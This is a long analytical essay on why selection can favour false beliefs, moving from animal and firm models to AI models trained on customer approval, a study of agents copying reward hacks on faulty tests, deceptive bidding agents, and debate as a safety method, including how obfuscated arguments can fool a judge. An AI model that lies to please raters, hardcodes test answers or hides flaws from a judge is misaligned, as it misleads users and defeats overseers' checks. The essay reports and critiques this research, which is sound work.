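The two situations are about equally common, so extra confidence helps if r − c/2 is greater than c, which means the prize must be worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. If the prize is worth 2 and the cost of a fight is 1, the gain in the first situation is 1.5 and the loss in the second is 1. If the prize is worth only 1, the gain falls to 0.5 and extra confidence is harmful. The condition also depends on uncertainty, because animals that could judge one another perfectly would gain nothing from claiming prizes they were bound to lose.

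But the model assumes that an animal claims the prize exactly when it thinks it is stronger than its rival. An animal with an accurate view of its own strength could do as well as an overconfident one by also claiming prizes when it thought it was slightly weaker. Rivals respond to an animal's strength, not its confidence, so they would treat both the same. The model therefore explains why animals might take more risks than their chances of winning a fight seem to justify, but it doesn't show that they do better with false beliefs than with accurate beliefs and a greater willingness to claim.

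### False beliefs that change what rivals do

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies agents who learn from experience but have ruled out the truth in advance. In its main example, two firms choose how much of a product to make. Suppose each unit costs $10 to make, and the price is $100 minus the total number of units, plus random noise. If both firms understand this, each makes 30 units and earns $900 on average.

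Now suppose a newcomer is sure that each extra unit lowers the price by only 50 cents, when the true drop is a dollar. It estimates how high the price would be if almost nothing were for sale from the prices it sees. Because it underestimates how much extra output lowers the price, it makes 45 units. An accurate rival that recognizes the newcomer cuts its output to 22.5 units to keep the price from falling further. The newcomer earns $1,012.50 and the rival $506.25.

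Experience does not correct the newcomer, because its forecasts are right on average. It concludes that the price is $66.25 minus 50 cents a unit, which gives $32.50 for 67.5 units. The true formula gives the same price for that quantity.

The false belief works as a commitment. If an accurate firm promised to make 45 units and its rival cut back to 22.5, it would then prefer to make only 33.75. A rival that foresaw this would not cut back so far. The newcomer would still make 45, because it believes that 45 is best.

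The mistake can spread through the whole market. When nearly every firm makes it, each produces 36 units and earns $648. This is less than the $900 that accurate firms earned when they competed only with one another, but more than the $576 that an accurate firm would earn in this market.

The advantage depends on rivals being able to tell which type of firm they face. He and Libgober show that if they never can, no false belief beats an accurate one in a setting like this. Rivals then treat both types of firm the same way, and the accurate firm chooses the better response. Merely considering more possibilities doesn't help either, because a newcomer that allowed for a range of price effects, including the true one, could learn the truth and behave like everyone else.

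In this example, a rigid false belief would work as well as one the firm adjusts. A firm would also make 45 units if it held a suitable fixed belief in which the price depended only on its own output. But when agents face several situations that they can't tell apart in advance, one rigid belief may not suit them all. He and Libgober identify conditions under which accurate agents are vulnerable only to agents who hold a false model but still learn from data. Such agents can do badly when rare and well when common, because they learn more useful false beliefs from encounters with one another.

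### Beliefs that sustain cooperation

False beliefs can also spread because they help neighbours. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can help the other at a smaller loss to itself. An agent does better by not helping, whatever the other player does.

Each of 500 agents had three neighbours and inherited a belief about the payoffs of the game. It learned from experience how often others cooperated, and chose whatever seemed best given that belief. The true payoffs determined how well it reproduced. In each cycle, a tenth of the agents died, and their neighbours competed to fill the empty places with offspring, which inherited their parents' beliefs with occasional small changes.

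When the benefit of cooperation was 4.3 times the cost, most agents came to believe they were playing a game where cooperating was the only sensible choice, and none ended up with the correct view of the game. When the benefit was only 2.1 times the cost, most agents evolved a roughly correct view, and cooperation was much rarer. These results agree with an earlier theory, which predicts cooperation on such a network when the benefit is more than three times the cost.

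The false belief succeeds because offspring live next to their parents. An agent that overvalues cooperation helps its neighbours, many of whom have inherited the same belief and help it in return. If the agents met at random, cooperation would not emerge. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) similarly lets perceptions of the costs and benefits evolve in the public goods game, in which players pay into a shared fund.

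But an agent that understood the payoffs perfectly and cared about its neighbours would make the same choices. Kaznatcheev and colleagues say that the inherited payoffs could represent emotions, such as a dislike of inequality, instead of mistakes. The simulation shows how selection can favour cooperation among agents who each pursue what they see as their own interest, but not that they have to be wrong about anything.

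### Does fitness beat truth?

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues make the much stronger claim that evolution generally drives accurate perception to extinction. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful even though they look nothing like the circuits and files behind them. They support this view with a theorem, which Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) prove in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*.

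The theorem compares two strategies for choosing among options such as foods or territories. Agents using either strategy have the same senses and know the probability and value to them of each state of the world. An agent using the "Truth" strategy works out the most likely state of the world given the sensation from each option, then chooses the option whose most likely state has the highest value. An agent using the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the value of all the possible states for each option, weighted by their probabilities given the sensation, and chooses the option with the highest average.

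In an example from Prakash and colleagues, retold here with smells, an animal chooses between two meals. Three foods could produce either smell.

| Food | Value | Its probability given smell A | Its probability given smell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and excellent | 20 | 8% | 20% |
| Common and fair | 4 | 69% | 20% |
| Common and slightly worse | 3 | 23% | 60% |
| Average value | | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Truth treats smell A as a food worth 4 and smell B as a food worth 3, so it chooses A. Fitness-only chooses B, which is worth more on average because it offers a better chance of the excellent food.

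The result depends mostly on how Truth is defined. This strategy discards all information about uncertainty and acts as if the most likely state were certain. Fitness-only uses the full set of correct probabilities, so it is more accurate by the measure used in earlier sections. It also maximizes expected fitness by definition, so its first choice could hardly be worse than Truth's. An animal that worked out accurate probabilities and then applied its payoffs would make the same choices as Fitness-only.

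Another premise is the chance that both strategies prefer the same sensation, which Prakash and colleagues put at 2/(n − 1) for n possible sensations. From this they conclude that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which approaches 1 as the number of sensations grows. But they get 2/(n − 1) by dividing the n possible matches by the number of pairs of different sensations, even though those pairs exclude the matches. With two sensations, 2/(n − 1) gives an impossible probability of 2.

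Even a corrected count would treat the two choices as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. If similar states have similar payoffs, and each sensation covers only a narrow range of states, the payoff of the most likely state will be close to the average payoff. Richer perception could therefore make the two strategies agree more often. This need not happen under the theorem, which allows payoffs to jump arbitrarily between states. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that there would be little reason to perceive the underlying quantity at all in such a world.

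The theorem also covers one payoff function at a time. Prakash and colleagues reply that it still applies if payoffs change, because both strategies face the same payoffs at every moment. But Fitness-only then has to recalculate its averages from the probabilities of the world's states whenever payoffs change, and an animal that perceived only "good" and "bad" could not do this. Feldman (2020) makes the related point in *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* that an organism can't observe an action's fitness in advance and has to estimate it using an internal model.

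Berke and colleagues used simulations to test the effect of varied payoffs. Their example is a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty water but finds the best food in fresh water. If it sees only whether a pool suits its eggs, it can't tell fresh water from water that is far too salty. In the simulations, agents saw each of 11 quantities of a resource as red or green, and could not change this perception when their task changed. The researchers counted perception as accurate if it preserved order, so that every quantity of one colour was larger than every quantity of the other.

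| Tasks | Simulations in which accurate perception became most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

It took so many tasks for accurate perception to become most common partly because many of the tasks were alike. When there were only two tasks but their payoffs overlapped very little, accurate perception became most common in every simulation.

These worlds are simple, and "accurate" here means little more than telling large quantities from small ones. The result also depends on perception staying the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks could use a separate distortion for each task. A species with very few goals might not need accurate perception either.

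Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that the complexity of actions matters as well as their variety. The animals in the theorem make a single simple choice between territories, for which a shortcut may be good enough. An animal that is running, grasping food and dodging a predator has to control many muscles at once. These movements all depend on the same positions in space, so a distortion that helped with one would usually spoil the others.

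Shortcuts can still survive where mistakes are rare or do little harm. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles, and Worden notes that this way of recognizing a mate could persist if bottles were rare. His argument is strongest for the perception of space. It gives much less reason to expect accuracy in beliefs that guide few actions, such as an animal's view of its own importance.

### Adaptive because false

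In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution had favoured for their own effects, rather than tolerated as side effects of a mind that usually works well. To pass their demanding test, a false belief must have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past, and its benefits must come from the belief itself. It must also provide a benefit that a sensible policy for acting on accurate beliefs could not.

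Exaggerated fear of predators fails the last requirement, because a calibrated animal with a low threshold for fleeing does just as well. Overconfidence in Johnson and Fowler's model also fails it. The firm's misjudgement of its effect on prices comes closer to meeting it, since an accurate firm would be tempted to abandon the same policy. But a firm that understood the market and enjoyed selling more than its rival could be just as committed to that policy.

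McKay and Dennett surveyed real candidates for false beliefs that evolution favours, and accepted only positive illusions, such as people's inflated views of their own abilities, their control over events and their future. They drew partly on research linking these illusions to better health. If optimism itself improves health, for example by reducing stress, an accurate pessimist could not get the same benefit by acting differently. But good health may explain part of the link, because healthy people have more reason to be optimistic.

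## Training and copying agents by success with a judge or customer

An animal has to act on its own false beliefs and usually suffers for it, but it can benefit from false beliefs in others. Suppose the company stops scoring its ten models against events and trains them on customers' ratings instead. A customer sees an answer but usually not the facts behind it, so a model is rewarded when the customer believes its claim, whether or not the claim is true.

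Selecting agents by approval can favour falsehood when the truth is disappointing, though a true claim is often just as easy to believe. A model that sincerely overrates a product earns the same approval as one that knowingly exaggerates, so selection can work against accuracy as well as honesty.

### When honesty pays more

Suppose a customer asks a sales agent whether some headphones are waterproof, and they are not. Saying yes brings the agent an extra profit of g if nobody finds out. With probability d the customer does find out, and the agent loses L instead, through refunds, fines or lost trade. Compared with telling the truth, the lie is worth on average

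(1 − d)g − dL

so honesty pays more when

d > g ÷ (g + L)

If an agent gains $20 from an uncaught lie and loses $80 from a caught one, honesty earns more than lying on average only if customers catch more than 20% of lies. If they catch only 5%, the loss has to exceed $380.

When a rater cannot check an answer, d is zero and selection favours lying if it brings any gain, however small. If one agent in a hundred lies at the start and liars get 5% more approval than the rest in every round, they make up half the population after about 94 rounds under the replicator equation.

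Judges also accuse honest agents by mistake. If this happens with probability f, and costs an honest agent the same L, honesty pays more only when

(d − f)L > (1 − d)g

If an agent gains $20 by being dishonest and the judge catches dishonesty 30% of the time, the penalty has to exceed about $47 to make honesty more profitable, assuming the judge never accuses honest agents. If the judge wrongly accuses 25% of honest agents, the penalty has to exceed $280. If the judge accuses honest and dishonest agents equally often, no penalty makes honesty more profitable.

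Customers may also learn to distrust claims as lies become common, which reduces the gain from lying. If 10% of lies are detected and each detected lie costs the seller $80, lying becomes unprofitable once distrust cuts the gain from $20 to about $9. Liars and honest agents can then coexist, but sellers whose headphones are waterproof also lose sales.

### Copying the top performers

A developer can apply this kind of selection very directly, by copying whole models. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, described a method that repeats four steps:

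1. Train a population of models in parallel, each with its own settings, such as how much it changes after each mistake.
2. Score every model.
3. Replace each model in the bottom fifth with a copy of a randomly chosen model from the top fifth, including its settings.
4. Multiply each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and resume training.

A trait that reliably puts a model at the top spreads quickly. If one model in a population of 40 has it, the number of copies roughly doubles each round until there are eight, which fill the top fifth. After that, eight more models acquire it each round, so the whole population has it after about seven rounds. Only rank counts, so the size of the advantage makes no difference, and the method favours models with variable scores, as contests do. Jaderberg and colleagues note that agents that get lucky while exploring spread quickly.

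The method selects for whatever the score measures. On a set of 3D games, it raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. A game awards points for what an agent does, so an agent can't raise its score through persuasion. If the score were a customer's opinion, the same four steps would spread whatever impressed customers. The score can also differ from what the models learn from in step 1. A developer could train every model on carefully checked facts and still end up with a population of persuasive models by copying the ones customers liked best.

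Selection by opinion can produce real improvements, though. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained image-generating models and selected them by a score computed from an image classifier's outputs. They measured the final results with a different classifier, because selecting on the final measure might have fitted the models to its quirks. The selected models beat the baseline on both measures (6.80 against 6.39 on the first, and 6.89 against 6.45 on the second). A second judge is a useful precaution, but it can't reveal errors that both judges share.

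### Competing for customers, voters and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when language models learn from an audience's choices. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who read both versions, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version and to predict the comments.

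Afterwards, GPT-4o compared new messages with the source material and flagged misleading ones.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
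| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou summarize the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise is also only from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, out of 1,024, which is within the variation between repeated runs of the checker. The increase for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing.

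Lies explain little of the success in sales. Llama's trained version won 5.9 percentage points more often than an even split, but its share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a certain defeat into a victory, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The rest must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggerations too mild for the checker to flag. Real people also preferred the trained version's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this confirms only that the pitches were more persuasive.

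The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, training still made sales pitches more misleading on average. But it did not change the average level of disinformation in the election task, and it slightly reduced encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media. Training on approval can therefore increase falsehood without any instruction to lie, but whether it does depends on what the audience likes.

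### Saying yes whatever the facts

The effect is much larger when a customer wants one particular answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants built on small Llama models. In each scenario, a customer wanted a feature, such as an 8K screen, and the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had it, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant said the product had the feature, before and after preference training.

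| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each of the three cases made up a third of the scenarios, so a customer who heard "yes" from the untrained assistant could be about 73% sure that the assistant had information to support that answer. After training, this fell to 39%, barely above the 33% the customer could have assumed without asking.

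The training seems to have changed what the assistant said more than what it believed, and so to have damaged its honesty much more than its accuracy. Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers of a multiple-choice question. They measured its indifference to the truth as 1 minus the strength of the correlation between its beliefs and its claims. Preference training raised this measure by 0.285.

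The trained assistants also made more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A judge who checked only whether each sentence was true would miss these. Liang and colleagues estimated that such a statement reduced the value of a customer's decision by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, on a scale where an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and the cheapest suitable one scores 1.

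This was an unusually strong test. The assistants came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger Llama model played the customer and chose between conversations by how satisfying they were at the time. Commercial preference training usually rewards many other qualities too. On two broader sets of questions, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues measured became only 4 to 10 percentage points more common.

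### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt to a judge without changing its weights, by reviewing what happened and revising its own instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 50 bidding scenarios. In one, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly promise everything the client wants. The client sees only the bids, while an auditor also sees each bidder's true abilities.

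Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their bidders were deceptive from the start. Without permission to deceive, they made at least one false claim in 84–94% of scenarios. After each bidder revised its instructions once, this rose to 90–98%, and the share of statements containing a falsehood rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. Win rates rose much more, from 2–10% to 20–48%. More lying may have contributed, but the bidders could also have learned to write better bids.

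The win rates are hard to interpret. The client was instructed to name a winner, but before any revision, the two bidders' win rates in single-round bidding add up to at most 20%, so the client apparently rejected both bids most of the time. Part of the later improvement may therefore have come from making bids the client would accept, rather than from beating a rival.

Ying and colleagues revised each agent's instructions only once, after a single session. To show that deception is evolutionarily stable, they would have had to follow a deceptive population for many rounds and test whether it resisted invasion by honest agents. The client also never learned what the auditor had found, so lying carried no penalty, and selection in the model above would then favour lying if it brought any gain. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, so any blind spot in its judgement could affect both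 the choice of winner and the count of lies. Human reviewers agreed with its choice of winner in 96% of a sample of 50 sessions.

Some agents received advice to win by being the best option without lying. With this advice, Gemini won every contract in a smaller test with ten scenarios, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from it, compared with fewer than four from agents without the advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign that honest persuasion takes more rhetorical effort, but they define the count as a measure of false claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how honest agents would have fared.

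When Ying and colleagues asked the agents to assess their own statements, those that had received neutral or honest advice identified all of their deceptions. In two of the three models tested, agents that had received advice to deceive missed about 30% of theirs.

### Cheating copied from teammates

Dishonest behaviour can also spread when agents see it succeed for others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could stop and report the fault, or it could break the instructions and cheat by writing code that recognized the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

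Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence telling the agents that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

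Other models varied widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Success with a flawed check therefore doesn't make every agent cheat, and differences in training may matter a great deal.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated, because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. An honest agent's warning worked well if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After such a warning,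 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

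These agents all had fixed weights, so the experiments show imitation within a team rather than selection by training. The habit also depended partly on the conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. A developer that trained new models on accepted work could make the habit more permanent, but Vaid did not test this.

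### Reputation and deposits

In all of these experiments, the agents lost little or nothing by lying or cheating. A reputation can change that, because a seller that loses its good name also loses future sales. If a good name is worth $10 a week and the seller has a 90% chance of staying in business each week, losing it costs $90 on average, but a seller about to close loses nothing. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

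Lei and colleagues built a simulated market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers chose the quality of their goods and could advertise a different quality, while buyers discovered the truth only after paying. When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers exploited the system. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they forfeited if a buyer successfully challenged it. A seller's profit on such a sale is

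price for the advertised quality − cost of the actual quality − deposit, if a buyer proves the claim false

Suppose a seller saves $10 by secretly delivering the worse version instead of the better one. If buyers successfully challenge half of these sales, a deposit above $20 makes the fraud unprofitable. An honest seller never loses its deposit, so buyers can treat a refusal to offer one as a warning. But this only works if someone can establish the truth after the sale, which may be impossible for many of the questions people ask an AI.

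Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, considered a marketplace that can't check claims and sees only how often customers complain. AI merchants that were told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure. Penalizing every complaint would hurt honest merchants, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Suppose a merchant's reputation recovers a tenth of its gap to a perfect score each round, and falls by the share of customers who complain. With 5% mistaken complaints, a perfectly honest merchant would end up with two and a half stars out of five.

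Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to a threshold slightly above the expected rate of mistakes. Above that threshold, they penalize merchants with good reputations more heavily, because buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less closely and so catch fewer lies. With their settings, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none. They assumed rather than measured how much scrutiny falls as reputation rises.

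The merchants fabricated much less when lying reduced their sales than when it carried no penalty. But the penalty had this effect only when merchants also received a note after each fall in their rating, reminding them to consider what might have caused it. Explaining the rules in advance did not produce the same self-correction. An agent with fixed weights has to connect the lost sales with its lies. Training by reward may not need the reminder, because it can strengthen whatever behaviour earned the higher score, even if the agent doesn't understand why.

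### Rating advice after the outcome

A developer can also wait to collect ratings until customers know how their purchases turned out. Liang and colleagues trained a second set of shopping assistants this way. The simulated customer decided what to buy, learned whether the product met its needs, and then rated the conversation. A false promise could still lead to a sale, but it could not change what the customer learned before giving the rating.

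Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two assistants, which differed only in when the simulated customers had given their ratings during training.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
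| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing counted as zero, so customers of the first assistant would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Their immediate ratings did not reflect this. Customers rated honest advice almost as highly at the time and much more highly later, so in this setting a developer would have given up almost nothing by rewarding it.

Later ratings suit shopping, because buyers soon find out whether a screen is 8K. People may not learn for decades that advice about a career or a pension was wrong, and simulating the outcome helps only if the simulation gets the relevant facts right. Later ratings can also miss some bad advice. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase would not have lost approval.

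## Adversarial debate in theory: when honest argument wins

A customer who can't check a model's answer could have a second model look for mistakes in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave more true and useful information, and each model's reward is the other's loss.

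Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare beaches or temperatures, because each debater attacks what looks like the weakest point in the other's case. The debaters choose their own answers, so both may give the same one.

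The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they show why it might be true even when the argument is far too long for the judge to read. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 divisions they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice's counts are all correct, Bob has no wrong count to pick.

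Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. But perfect play may require enormous computing power. Bob, for example, has to count the primes himself to pick the right half.

### The share of honest debaters

Debate also works as a selection rule if a developer copies models in proportion to their wins. Suppose a share x of the debaters are honest, the rest are dishonest, and they meet at random. Two debaters of the same type each win half the time, and an honest debater beats a dishonest one with probability h, the honest win rate. The average win rates are then

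honest: x/2 + (1 − x)h

dishonest: x(1 − h) + (1 − x)/2

The difference between them is h − ½, whatever x is. The replicator equation in continuous time therefore becomes

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(h − ½)

If h is above ½, honest debaters take over from any starting share above zero, and if it is below ½, they die out. The two types can't settle into a stable mix, whereas honest and dishonest sellers can when customers become more suspicious.

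If copying happens in separate rounds and h is 0.6, honest debaters grow from 1% of the population to a majority in about 25 rounds. If h is 0.51, this takes about 230 rounds. If h is 0.4, honest debaters who start at 99% become a minority in about 25 rounds. Experiments have to establish what h is for real models and judges.

### Honest only when honesty wins

Honest debaters may not survive even if h is above ½, because h is an average over questions. Suppose the judge can follow the argument on 80% of questions, and honest debaters beat dishonest ones on 75% of these. On the other 20%, the judge believes a popular misconception, and honest debaters win only 30% of the time. Overall, h is 0.66.

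Another possible debater is selectively honest, telling the truth when the judge can follow the argument and defending the misconception when the judge believes it.

| Win rate of | Against always honest | Against always dishonest | Against selectively honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 50% | 66% | 46% |
| Always dishonest | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Selectively honest | 54% | 70% | 50% |

The selectively honest debater's win rate is four percentage points higher than the always honest debater's against every opponent, so its share grows relative to the always honest debater's in any population. If it starts as 1% of an otherwise always honest population, it becomes the majority in about 60 rounds. Its advantage equals the share of questions on which honesty usually loses, multiplied by the gap between ½ and the honest win rate on those questions.

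Fully honest debaters are therefore safe from replacement only if honesty wins at least half the time on every kind of question that debaters can recognize. The replacement could also be hard to notice, because a developer would probably test the models on questions whose answers people can check, and the selectively honest debater is likely to tell the truth on those.

### Judges who pick the wrong winner

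Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. An honest debater may need a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or identifying questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

An unbiased judge can also get the answer wrong if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled debates in which the debaters can only reveal true facts. The judge updates correctly on each fact, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts do, and each part has a 90% chance of working. All ten work, but the judge starts 35% confident that the machine does. The honest debater shows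 the judge one working part at a time, while its opponent stalls with irrelevant facts. After three parts the judge is 48% confident, so "no" wins, but a fourth raises that to 53%, so "yes" wins. Kovařík and Carey proved that optimal play leads to the exact truth if each debater can make as many arguments as there are relevant facts.

The rule for awarding the win can also favor the dishonest debater. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) give the example of an honest debater who says a claim is 98% likely to be true and a dishonest one who says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the truth the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, so h is 0.02. Barnes and Christiano therefore recommend rewarding debaters with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the honest debater scores about 0.09 nats higher on average.

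### Designing the rule for choosing a winner

A carefully designed rule can sometimes reveal which side is right even when both sides' arguments look equally good. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly helped or hurt productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and the politician has time to check four historical examples from each. One economist could cite 32 examples and the other only 8, but both can produce four, so asking for examples doesn't help the politician decide who is right.

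The politician can instead reward flexibility. Suppose the politician announces a random ranking of all the examples and favours the economist who presents the highest-ranked one. The economist with 32 examples has an 80% chance of winning, since each of the 40 is equally likely to be at the top. Ranking every possible set of four examples works much better. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the first wins 99.8% of the time.

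This method works even if neither economist knows what the other could cite. If both know, the politician can do better by highlighting some sets at random, few enough that the weaker side can present only a handful of them. Highlighted sets beat all others, and the politician randomly decides in advance which highlighted sets beat each other. The stronger side can then almost always find a set that beats whatever the weaker side presents. As one side's advantage in available arguments grows, the chance of a wrong decision falls faster than any fixed power of that advantage.

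Finding an error-free rule is much harder. Heckett and Conitzer proved that even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Their rules assume that the judge can verify each argument and that the correct side has more arguments available. If a false claim has more true anecdotes in its favour, the rules help the wrong side.

### Obfuscated arguments

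In the debate about primes, Bob wins because he knows which half of the range contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A quick test can show that the product of two huge primes has factors, but finding them is far harder. Alice can falsely claim that such a number has no factors, and support this by claiming that it has none below some number X and none above X. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor.

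The method doesn't depend on prime numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second statement is false, and if A is false, the first one is. So exactly one is false, but Bob can't tell which. Alice can then split each statement in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks one at random has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of missing it.

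If the judge refused to trust long arguments, some honest debaters would lose too, because honest arguments can also be long and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half of each was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, although they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

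They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. That is possible if the argument is short compared with the computing power available, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not overturn it. The main replies since then have each relied on one of these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require one debater, Alice, to write out her entire argument in steps a person could check. Her opponent, Bob, picks one step, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because Bob can check every step himself.

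An honest Alice needs only slightly more computing power than solving the problem takes, and an honest Bob has to predict what a person would say about each step. If human judgements are consistent, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol covers any question whose answer a person could verify by reading the whole argument, however tedious.

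Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judges who disagree with one another. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to state what percentage of people would agree that the study is clearly flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if about 75% of them agree. As long as small changes in these percentages can't greatly change the argument's conclusion, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. This would be enough for honest debaters to take over in the selection model.

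The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can be very large. Even if the probability of the conclusion changes by no more than the raters' probabilities do, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version would surely need far fewer, because the constants come from a general proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when judges are consistently wrong about some steps.

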